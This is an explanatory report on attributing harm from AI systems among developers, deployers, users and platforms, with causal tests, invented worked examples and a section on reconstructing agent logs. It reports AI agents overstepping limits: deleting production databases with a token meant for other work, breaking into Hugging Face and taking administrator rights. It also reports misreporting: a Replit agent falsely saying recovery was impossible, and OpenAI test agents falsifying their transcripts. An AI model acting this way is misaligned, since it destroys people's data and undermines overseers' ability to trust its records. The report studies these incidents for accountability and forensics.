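# Attributing harmful AI outcomes among developers, deployers, users and markets

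## The parties, and what it means to hold one responsible

Attributing a harm that involves artificial intelligence means working out which people and organisations caused it, which of them deserve blame, and which must compensate for the loss. This is hard because an AI system rarely has a single maker and a single operator. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a customer connects the product to its own accounts and passwords. The product then acts on machines, or in markets, that somebody else runs. When something goes wrong, each party can often truthfully say that another made the decisive mistake.

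In April 2026, PocketOS, a company that sells software to car rental firms, had a coding agent working on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, bidding or running code, rather than only answering questions.) Cursor made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account, which *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) summarises, the agent hit a credential mismatch, searched the codebase for a way forward and found an access token meant for unrelated work on web domains. It used the token to send one delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

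The parties immediately gave different explanations. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor's agent and also Railway's API (the interface through which programs send commands), which had not asked for confirmation. Railway's chief executive spoke of a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Online commenters mostly blamed Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, conceded more than the chief executive had in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that did so through the API had no such period. Narrower tokens existed, but "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway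 recovered the data after about 30 hours of disruption. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic appeared to have commented on its part in the incident.

### Who controls what

Four roles recur in cases like this, and what separates them is what each can change.

The developer builds or trains the model or the system, and so controls how it tends to behave before anyone gives it a job. There may be several developers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, which plans, and surrounding software, which gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. That software may also include approval checkpoints. At PocketOS, Anthropic's training affected how the model behaved when it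 got stuck, and Cursor's software affected whether a person had to approve the next step.

The deployer puts the system to use and controls its instructions, tools, permissions, goals and budgets. PocketOS was the deployer and could have removed the stray token. The user gives the system its task or receives its output. PocketOS was also the user here, but a customer who uses a bank's chatbot has no say in how the bank set it up.

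The platform operator runs the place where the parties or their systems meet, and controls its rules. Railway comes close to this role, since it decided what a token gave access to and whether a deletion could be undone. The operator of an advertising auction fits the role more fully. The auction automatically decides which advertisement a person sees and what the advertiser pays. The result depends on the operator's rules and also on rival bidders, whom no single advertiser controls.

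One company can fill two roles, which leaves fewer parties that might be responsible. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the production database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform it ran on.

### Cause, blame and payment

Calling a party "responsible" for a harm can mean that it caused the harm, that it deserves blame for it, or that it is legally liable to pay for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these senses using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In this scheme, a party is causally responsible if it was a cause of the harm, even a small one. Blame and legal liability normally require this causal link, but the link is never enough for either. Vicarious liability, where one party answers for another's conduct, complicates the requirement.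 The paper adds role-responsibility, which covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Whether a party neglected such a duty bears on blame, and the law sets its own duties.

A party can help cause a harm without deserving blame for it. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer is one of the causes, because its checkout completed the sale. But the retailer saw a valid access token, which the shopper might have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems. It is hard to say what the retailer should have done differently with the information it had.

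A party can owe compensation for a mistake it did not write. In 2024 New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that wrongly advised business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that advice. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers to treat AI systems roughly as medieval English law treated dogs. Under it, the organization behind a low-risk system with a clear owner would correct the system's errors and compensate anyone they harmed. People could still blame the city for launching a chatbot that gave wrong legal advice, but compensation would not have to wait until that dispute was settled.

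Who pays can depend on facts unrelated to anyone's conduct. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A shopper's position after the same error will therefore depend on which card was on file.

Porter and colleagues take the standard view that AI systems cannot be held liable because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. People still blame them. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself in 97 of 389 usable responses. Oddly, they did this more often in the two scenarios where the researchers had the deployer contribute to the harm (39.6% and 37.1%) than in the two where they did not (15.6% and 9.5%). One juror assigned the AI only 20%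 of the fault for leaking a manuscript because they considered it the deployer's job to teach the system about confidentiality.

The study's second phase matters more for victims. Fault that jurors had first assigned to the AI moved to the victim or the user, whose shares rose by more than they would have if the AI's share had been divided among the remaining parties in proportion to their shares. A juror who blames the AI may therefore end up assigning fault to the person it harmed. These were mock verdicts, and the judges, lawyers and instructions in a real trial could change the result.

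People's ratings also depend on which parties are mentioned. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found in experiments that adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The choice of which parties to list therefore shifts some of the blame, and leaving out the developer makes the user look worse. Porter and colleagues likewise warn, on philosophical grounds, that the human closest to the accident makes a convenient scapegoat, however little that person controlled.

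### Harms that come from the combination

An interaction harm depends on the choices of several parties, none of which would have produced it at the same scale alone. The PocketOS deletion largely fits this description, since a small company lost its records through a combination of three choices. Storing an account-wide token in a file is poor practice, but the token can sit there for years without hurting anyone. Railway's API carried out any authenticated command at once, and automated build scripts had always relied on this. The agent looked for another route when the first one failed, which is usually what customers pay for.

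This differs from a single defect that several parties failed to catch. MyCity's advice about tips was false no matter who asked for it. The city could have found the error in testing, and a business owner could have checked with a lawyer, but either would have been catching an error that already existed. One way to tell the two situations apart is to put the suspect component in an ordinary setting, with everyone else behaving normally, and ask whether the harm still occurs. The chatbot's advice would still be false, but most of the token's danger would be gone. This test works better than counting the parties who could have prevented the harm, because there are many in both situations.

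PocketOS is a mixed case. When Crane confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. Such a self-report may not be reliable, but deleting a volume on a guess is a defect in its own right. A token limited to domain work would still have stopped the command, and a 48-hour delay would have reduced the deletion to a nuisance. The size of the loss therefore came from the agent's defect combined with missing safeguards, as is probably true of most real cases.

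*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares PocketOS with two similar deletions, the Replit case and one at DataTalks.Club, where in February 2026 a coding agent destroyed a production database and its automated snapshots. Replit's platform could roll the deletion back, although the agent had told the user this was impossible. Amazon's support staff found an internal snapshot for DataTalks.Club a day later. In all three cases, the lasting damage depended heavily on copies that the infrastructure provider happened to keep, though the provider had not given the agent its task.

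Who can prevent a harm that arises from interactions between agents depends on how far anyone's authority reaches. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by this. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can change any part of the system. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can change every part, and their incentives may conflict. On the open internet there is no central authority, and some failures appear only across a whole population of agents. There may be no single organisation that should have stopped such a failure.

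### A disputed case in the laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat channels and their own virtual machines, and had twenty researchers interact with them over two weeks. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and held administrative control, and was therefore its deployer in the terms above. In one case, somebody other than the owner asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so with that person's approval it reset its entire local email setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand, and the email remained on the mail provider's servers.

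Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates without choosing among them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the makers of the software framework who gave the agent unrestricted control of its machine, and the developer whose training left the model vulnerable to this kind of escalation. They observe that psychology studies how people assign blame, philosophy how they should, and law how institutions assign it, and that the answers differ.

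Some of the dispute, though, is about facts that could be settled before anyone applies a theory of blame. In their discussion, the authors write that the agent deleted the owner's "entire mail server", but their account of the incident describes a local setup and an intact mailbox, and so a different harm. They also blame the framework's makers for the unrestricted access, yet their description of the experiment appears to list it among the project's own choices. If the laboratory made that choice, much of the case against the framework's makers becomes a case against the owner's side.

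### What the answer is for

The right method depends on why somebody wants an attribution. A person seeking compensation needs a party able to pay, and a sum. A simple rule can supply the payer with very little causal detail. PYMNTS reports a New York enforcement attorney's view that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, and to apply that rule one needs to know only what the instructions were and what the agent did. An insurer wants more. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* scores the PocketOS incident for the strength of its controls, and finds that the score would improve only with changes on both sides. PocketOS would have had to put production credentials, deletion commands and backups beyond the agent's reach or behind independent approval, and Railway would have had to store backups well away from the production system. (Railway did keep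 off-site disaster copies, so it may already have met part of the second condition.)

The purpose of deterrence is to prevent future harm, so it matters who could have prevented this harm at reasonable cost and would behave differently next time if made to pay. Making the shopper who had already said "do not buy" pay would deter very little. An investigator concerned with deterrence needs to know what each party could foresee and what precautions would have cost. A claim for compensation under a simple rule may not require these facts.

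When the aim is to repair a system, fault is mostly a distraction. The engineer wants to find every point where a change would prevent a recurrence, including points where nobody did anything wrong. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the API within days, without first settling whether Crane had been careless. Some institutions go further and avoid the language of fault altogether. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is associated with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues reasonably object that nobody can understand how an injury came about without talking about causes. They propose saying plainly that identifying a cause does not by itself establish who is to blame.

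A public explanation first has to identify the parties correctly. ABC News's report on PocketOS at one point attributed Cursor's code editor to Railway, and a reader who took that literally would have held Railway responsible for the agent's conduct as well as Railway's own.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) formalizes this with a three-way table in which the entry R[p, ω, d] is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the responsibility of party p for harm event ω along dimension d. Each dimension also has a weight for its relative importance, which the paper recommends recording openly. The weights depend on the purpose of the assessment. An insurer and a repair engineer could agree on every entry in the table and still rank the parties differently because they care about different dimensions. According to the paper, one can compute the table from the parties' identities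 alone when full records are missing, but the resulting numbers show who was involved and indicate little about how much each party's conduct mattered.

An investigator therefore starts by describing the harm exactly, listing the parties and testing, for each, whether different conduct would have changed the outcome. That test needs facts, so the investigator next reconstructs what the systems did and finds the part that failed. Controlled experiments can sometimes separate the parties' contributions when records don't show them, as often happens in advertising auctions and other markets with many competing systems. The remaining steps are to assign a share to each cause, decide which parties are legally liable and divide the damages among them. Some losses will be no party's fault, a problem philosophers discuss as the responsibility gap, and somebody has to bear those too.

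## Testing whether each party's conduct made a difference

Lawyers and engineers usually start with the but-for test. A factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. A harm can have many such causes. At PocketOS, the stored token, the API's lack of a delay and the agent's search for another route were all but-for causes.

### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test works as long as each cause was necessary for the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest fire. If the fire needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, both are but-for causes. But if either would have been enough, the forest still burns if we remove only one, so the test implies that neither caused the fire.

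In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) distinguish duplicative from pre-emptive causation. In duplicative causation, two fires merge and destroy a house that each would have destroyed alone. In pre-emptive causation, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. Under the but-for test, neither fire counts as a cause in either situation, even though the first fire clearly destroyed the house in the pre-emptive one. Wright and Puppe add that such cases are not rare in the courts.

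With trading agents, two sufficient causes can act at once, or one can pre-empt the other. In an invented example, a borrower has pledged tokens as security for a loan, and the lender will sell them if their price falls below $10. Agents A and B, which belong to different firms, each submit a sell order large enough to push the price below $10 on its own. In the batch version, the exchange fills both orders at the same moment. In the sequential version, A's order arrives slightly earlier, the price collapses, and the exchange halts trading and rejects B's order. The borrower loses the tokens in both versions, but the but-for test clears each firm because the loss would have happened without that firm's order.

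One possible fix is to describe the harm in more detail, as the loss of the tokens at 10:02 through a sale that A's order set off. A's order was necessary for that loss. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer, since the same method would prove that a victim's hat contributed to an injury if the description included the hat. Another possible fix is to remove both orders together. This gives a sensible result for the batch version, but in the sequential version it also implicates B, whose order the exchange never filled.

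Some courts have turned to common sense instead. The Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* describes a leading case in which Chief Justice Mason preferred a "common sense" approach to the but-for test. Wright and Puppe complain that phrases like this are labels for a conclusion that nobody has explained. Another worry with AI is that common sense may be biased. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports an experiment that split an AI system into a language model and an agentic tool, and participants judged the tool to be more causal. That judgment may be right in a given incident, but as a general habit it would favour model developers over the companies that build agents.

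### The NESS test

Richard Wright's revision, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), builds on work by Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was necessary to complete a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. A condition can be a cause even if the harm would have happened without it, through another set.

For the batch version of the trading example, the steps are as follows.

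1. List the conditions that actually existed: A's order, B's order, an open market, too few buyers, and the $10 clause in the loan.
2. Pick out a set that was enough for the loss. A's order, the open market, the shortage of buyers and the loan clause will do. B's order is not in the set.
3. Take A's order out of that set. What remains is no longer enough, so A's order was a cause.

Repeating the same steps with the agents swapped shows that B's order was also a cause. In the sequential version, only A's order was a cause. Any set built around B's order must include an open market when the order arrived, but the exchange had already halted trading by then, so the set was never complete.

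The test also covers contributions that were neither necessary nor enough alone. Wright and Puppe give the example of three votes in favour of a motion that needed two. No single vote was decisive or could have carried the motion alone, but each was enough when combined with one other. The same is true of three trading agents that each sell half the amount needed to crash a price.

Halpern (2014) argues in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that the weak point of Wright's test is the word "sufficient", which Wright never defines formally. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the set of conditions for death by poisoning was incomplete, because Pamela was not alive when the poison would have taken effect. Halpern replies that the poison and the drinking were already sufficient for her death in the ordinary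 sense, since either she was alive when the poison took effect and it killed her, or she was already dead. He also asks why, if the set must include her being alive, it should not also include her having no immunity and nobody giving her an antidote.

In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) correctly interprets Wright as meaning that every condition of a causal law was present, which is a stronger claim than that the outcome was bound to follow. A structural equation, which records how some facts determine another, can express this stronger claim precisely. Beckers proposes a compromise that keeps the NESS test and adds a weak requirement that the cause make a difference.

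### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start from such equations. For the sequential trade, let A and B equal 1 if each agent submits its order, let FA and FB equal 1 if the exchange fills it, and let L equal 1 if the borrower loses the tokens:

- FA = A
- FB = 1 if B = 1 and FA = 0
- L = 1 if FA = 1 or FB = 1

In the actual events, A, B, FA and L are 1, and FB is 0. Under Halpern's 2015 version of the definition, a fact or group of facts is an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions.

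1. The facts and the harm both occurred.
2. Changing those facts would have avoided the harm, while the analyst holds some set of other variables (possibly none) at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

If the analyst sets only A to 0, the exchange fills B's order and the borrower still loses the tokens. But the exchange did not in fact fill B's order, so the analyst may also hold FB at 0. The borrower then keeps the tokens, so A's order is a cause of the loss. B's order is not a cause, because setting B to 0 leaves FA at 1 and the tokens lost, whatever else the analyst holds fixed.

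The batch version needs only one equation, L = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1. Saving the tokens requires changing both orders, so the two orders together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". An ordinary but-for cause meets the second condition with nothing held fixed.

The result depends on the causal model. If the analyst leaves out FA and FB, the sequential story has the same equation as the batch story, and B becomes part of a cause. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because people can then argue about which model fits the events. Here the exchange's record of filled orders would show which one does.

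There are many rival definitions of causation, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve. They mostly disagree about difficult cases, such as those with unequal contributions. Halpern's 2014 paper takes an example from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The larger discharge is a but-for cause. Wright would also count the smaller one, because 13 units plus "at least one" of the other 15 make a sufficient set. Puppe rejects this reasoning. Halpern, using an older version of his definition, says the answer depends on what the larger polluter could have done. If it could only discharge all 15 units or none, the smaller discharge was not a cause, but if it could have released 4 units, the smaller discharge was a cause. Under the stricter 2015 definition, the smaller discharge is not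 a cause in either model. The same dispute could arise over trading firms with unequal sell orders.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply the 2015 definition to groups of AI agents and robots. Their system first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then tests the rest. It can treat an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to send a halt command, as a possible cause. They prove that the results match a NESS analysis based on minimal sufficient sets in models where adding a factor never prevents the harm.

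Du and Chen also describe an attack that shows why causation alone cannot settle blame. A malicious insider sets an agent to issue a harmful command whenever an innocent party's message appears, and to behave normally otherwise. The innocent message is then a true but-for cause of the command. Du and Chen therefore report breach of duty separately from causation, and call a party culpable only if they find both.

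### A worked case: the sales assistant

These definitions apply to a single event whose mechanism is known, but investigators often know only how frequently harm occurs. In an invented case, a shop's AI assistant misleads some customers. Three factors may be present: D, a model that its developer trained to please; C, the deployer's instruction to push sales; and M, rival assistants whose offers customers mention in conversation.

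| Factors present | Misleading cases per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---:|
| None | 4 |
| D | 10 |
| C | 16 |
| M | 4 |
| D + C | 52 |
| D + M | 22 |
| C + M | 28 |
| D + C + M | 100 |

With all the factors present, there are 100 cases. The test removes one factor at a time. Removing D leaves 28 cases, so it prevents 72. Removing C prevents 78, and removing M prevents 48. These reductions add up to 198, although only 96 cases exceed the background rate of 4.

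A case that needed all three factors is counted in all three figures, and the average excess case is counted just over twice. Each figure correctly estimates what one change would prevent, but because of this overlap the figures cannot serve as shares. Adding each factor with the other two absent gives too small a total. D adds 6, C adds 12 and M adds nothing, which leaves most of the 96 unexplained. One way to get shares that add up to the total is to use Shapley values, which average each party's effect over every order in which the parties could be added.

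An engineer trying to fix the system can use these figures without adjustment, provided they are recalculated after each change. Dropping the sales instruction prevents 78 cases, and retraining the model after that prevents only 18 more.

### Choosing the baseline

"Without D" could mean several things. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that a counterfactual question is precise only once somebody has specified the alternative. Wright and Puppe give the example of a driver who was going ten miles per hour over the speed limit. The alternative could be that the driver kept to the limit, or that the driver was playing golf instead.

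Depending on the baseline, the conduct of the sales assistant's developer can account for all of the harm or none of it. The figure below for the legal baseline is also invented, based on a rule that restricts training a model to please people but doesn't ban it.

| Baseline for the developer | Cases under the baseline | Difference from 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No product at all | 0 | 100 |
| A reasonable design, without training to please | 28 | 72 |
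| Usual industry practice, if other developers train the same way | 100 | 0 |
| What the law required | 60 | 40 |

The no-product baseline is useful for deciding whether to release an assistant at all. It is a poor way to distinguish the parties' contributions, because removing the deployer's whole service would also prevent all 100 cases. It also assumes that, without the assistant, the shop would not have hired salespeople who misled customers.

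Comparing the actual system with a reasonable alternative design isolates the disputed choice, but someone has to show that the alternative was available and would have worked. In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) discuss a driverless car with failed brakes and barriers on both sides. They argue that holding the car's software responsible would be unjustified if it had no way to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

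Comparing a developer's conduct with usual practice shows whether customers would have done better elsewhere. But if all developers share a bad practice, none of them counts as a cause of harm under this test, since each can point to the others. Wright and Puppe treat "the victim would have been no worse off" as a possible limit on liability, separate from causation, and apply it only to alternatives for which nobody is responsible. A competitor's equally misleading model does not seem to qualify, because the competitor is responsible for it.

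The legal baseline follows from their view that the law requires a link between the injury and the *wrongful aspect* of the conduct. For a speeding driver, the comparison is the same journey at the legal speed. Where the law requires only reasonable care, this baseline may be the same as the reasonable design. If it is unclear what the law required, the resulting number is also unclear.

An analyst can easily make the mistake of using different baselines for different parties, such as usual practice for the developer and no product for the deployer. Computing each party's figure under several baselines exposes this mistake. If the ranking changes, the parties' real disagreement is about what each ought to have done.

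### From rates to a single case

A customer who sues wants to know about one conversation. Dawid and colleagues use aspirin to show how a question about one case differs from a question about overall rates. In their example, 30% of people who take aspirin recover from a headache, compared with 12% of those who don't. Those rates help Ann decide whether to take aspirin, but they can't establish whether the aspirin she took yesterday cured her headache, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

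*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. Calculating this probability from the sales table requires two assumptions.

The first is no confounding: the conversations with and without the factor are otherwise comparable. Then the 28 cases without D show what would have happened in the full case if D alone had been absent. The other assumption is no preventive effect, meaning that D never protects a customer whom the assistant would otherwise have misled. Then all 28 of those cases are among the 100 that actually occurred, and the remaining 72 needed D. The probability of necessity is 72/100, or 0.72. In general,

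probability of necessity = (rate with factor − rate without it) / rate with factor = 1 − 1/relative risk,

where the relative risk is the rate with the factor divided by the rate without it. The same calculation gives (100 − 22)/100 = 0.78 for C and (100 − 52)/100 = 0.48 for M. The three probabilities sum to 1.98, which is no contradiction, because one case can have several necessary causes.

Civil courts commonly ask whether a party's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Applied mechanically, that standard counts the developer and the deployer as causes but excludes the rivals, whose probability of causation is 0.48. Over all 100 cases, the developer counts as a cause every time, even though 28 would have happened anyway. The rivals never count as a cause, although 48 of the cases would not have happened without them.

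The rivals' exclusion is also fragile because it assumes that their presence never prevents harm. Tian and Pearl show that if a factor can sometimes prevent harm, the formula gives only a lower bound, and for the rivals the upper bound is 1. Suppose that 3 customers per 1,000 avoid being misled because they check a claim with a rival's assistant. Of the 52 cases that would occur without rivals, only 49 then occur with them. The other 51 of the actual 100 cases would not have occurred without the rivals, which puts the rivals above the 50% threshold.

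Confounding can make the estimated probability of necessity too high or too low. In sales records, for example, shops with many rivals might also be the ones that sell more complicated products. If their assistants would have misled 60 customers per 1,000 without any rivals, rather than 52, the rivals' probability of necessity would fall to 0.40. Tian and Pearl give a correction for cases where both experimental and observational data are available.

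Not all courts apply the threshold mechanically. Under the two assumptions, a probability above 0.5 corresponds to a relative risk above 2. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports that American legal authorities are divided on whether claimants must show a relative risk above 2, and that an Australian court asked whether it was actually persuaded of causation, which it might be even at a lower relative risk. A relative risk below 2 does not disprove causation, because the formula gives only a lower bound when prevention is possible.

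"The rivals" may be several companies. Suppose there are five, and any one of them alone would create all the competitive pressure. Removing a single company then prevents no cases, so each has a probability of necessity of zero, even though removing all five would prevent 48 cases. This is the two-fires problem again, and the NESS test would count each company as a cause in the cases that depended on that pressure.

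## Reconstructing an agent system's actions and finding the part that failed

The causation tests above can be applied only if somebody knows what happened. In the trading example, the exchange's record of filled orders was enough to clear agent B. Records of what AI agents did are usually incomplete and split among several companies, and in at least one serious case the agents altered them.

In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and accessed private data. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent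 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and, at some length, what they could not check.

### Who holds which record

| Record | Who usually holds it | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Developer | The chance to re-run the same model, or to tell whether an update came before the failure |
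| Configuration | Deployer, and the maker of the agent's software | The difference between what the model tends to do and what somebody told it to do |
| Messages and written reasoning | Developer or whoever hosts the model | Signs that the agent misread its task or took instructions from the wrong source |
| Tool calls | Deployer, and the service that received the call | Proof of what the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
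| Permissions | Platform that issued the access, and the deployer | Whether anyone had allowed the action, and who |
| Handovers between companies' agents | Each company, for its own side | The point at which an instruction changed or disappeared |
| Identity of the agent's operator | Whoever issued its credentials, and often nobody | A company to ask about everything else |

A full account of the PocketOS deletion would draw on information from four companies. Railway knew what the stray token allowed, Anthropic knew which model had answered, Cursor knew when its software asked for approval, and PocketOS knew what it had told the agent to do.

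The most useful records come in pairs, so that an investigator can check one against the other. A tool call, for example, should leave one trace in the agent's transcript and another at the service that received it. Wijk and colleagues used such pairs to estimate how much agent activity was missing from their data. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them were writing to each other on an improvised message board inside a shared internal store of software packages. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts had gaps, so the researchers could see only a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

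Some of the gaps came from machines that reset and lost their recent history. The agents caused other problems deliberately. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The researchers found only small and obvious tests of this trick, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the package store caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and two days later switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message that earlier agents had left. The switch was a sensible engineering decision, but it left the outside researchers with only one transcript from before it.

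The order of events can also determine who caused what, as it did for the two trading agents. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the missing times among the weak points in the evidence. Another weak point is that OpenAI did not copy the message board until July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the store. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board, because they saw attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded. However, they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made.

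### Logging handovers and identifying agents

OpenAI ran every agent in its case, but reconstruction gets harder when agents from different companies pass work to each other. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a coordinating agent from company X that hands a task to an agent from company Y, which then calls one from company Z. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handover, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.

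Suppose a customer asks X's agent for a cheap hotel room that can be cancelled. X's agent asks Y's agent for a cheap room, and Y's agent books one that can't be cancelled. X's records show a correct request from the customer and a wrong booking. Y's records, if it kept any, show that its agent did as it was asked. Only a record of the instruction that passed between the agents would show where the cancellation condition disappeared. Without that record, as Srinivasan points out, a claimant can hardly prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

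Investigators also have to be able to trace the log to a company. Srinivasan therefore proposes a standard that ties each agent to its developer in a way others can verify, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces their own controls depend on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had trouble establishing identity, because anyone could post on their message board under any name. One agent set off an unwanted response by accidentally posting as another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 of them had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but identifying that holder takes a registry or a company that vouches for the key. People and programs also have to check the signatures, and at least one agent acted on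 a signed message without doing so.

Some of the groundwork for tracing harm exists. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative that makes agent identity a research priority. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and Anthropic and Google have each published a protocol for communication across company boundaries. Srinivasan thinks a law is still needed to make anyone use these tools for tracing harm.

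One drawback of such a law is reduced privacy. A log with the full text of each instruction would include whatever the customer typed, and every company in the chain would have a copy. Companies could instead exchange a fingerprint of each message (a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes) and keep the text itself for an investigator to request. But a company might delete its text, which nobody could recover from the fingerprint.

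Analysis can also be expensive. The Hugging Face researchers estimate that in six days they used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI gave them for free. A small firm suing over a lost database would have to pay for its own analysis.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. It also removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers wrote that, apart from the redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. But those conclusions were about what the agents did, and anyone asking whether the training was at fault would need the kind of detail that OpenAI withheld.

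*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* responds to the objection that record-keeping favours large companies and slows down useful products. It argues that the real obstacle to adopting agents is a lack of trust, which good records would help to build. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but it gives a single company little reason to pay for records. The paper argues earlier that a self-interested company won't test agents in combination, because it would bear the cost while everyone benefits. Logging has the same problem, so this earlier argument supports a legal duty to keep records better than the paper's reply to the objection does.

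### Re-running the system with one part changed

A log records only one run, so an investigator who wants to know which part mattered can rerun the system with one part replaced. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* lists such replays as one way to estimate a party's causal contribution, and adds that the replacement should fill the same role as the original part. If the investigator deleted the model instead of replacing it, the system could not run.

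The procedure has four steps.

1. Build a copy of the environment in which the agent can do no real damage.
2. Run the original combination many times and count how often the harm occurs.
3. Replace one part, leave everything else alone, and repeat the runs.
4. Compare the two rates.

Step 2 is needed even though everyone already knows that the harm occurred, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The same agent may therefore act differently each time it is given the same task.

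In an invented example, a hotel chain's AI assistant starts paying refunds that nobody approved. In the same week, the developer released a new version of the model and the hotel rewrote the assistant's instructions, telling it to settle complaints quickly. The investigator runs each combination of old or new model and old or new instructions 200 times and counts the unapproved refunds.

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
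|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| New model | 10 (5%) | 62 (31%) |

The new model alone raises the refund rate by 3 percentage points from its 2% baseline, and the new instructions alone raise it by 4. If these effects simply added up, both changes together would produce refunds in 2 + 3 + 4 = 9% of runs. They produce them in 31%, so the other 22 points come from combining the two.

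A developer that tests its new model with standard instructions will see 5% and can honestly report a slight increase. If the hotel tried its instructions on the old model before the update, it saw 6% and can report much the same. The failure appears in the bottom right cell, where the new model runs with the hotel's instructions, and neither company has a reason to test that combination unless it knows about the other's change. Restoring either the old model or the old instructions would prevent most of the refunds, so no single part can be identified as the one that failed.

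Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. The standard error of a rate p measured over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of a difference combines those of the rates used to calculate it. At 200 runs per cell, the combined effect of 22 points has a margin of error of about 8 points at the 95% level, so it is real. The 3 points that the new model adds under the old instructions have a margin of about 3.6, so that effect might not be real. The investigator would need nearly 600 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

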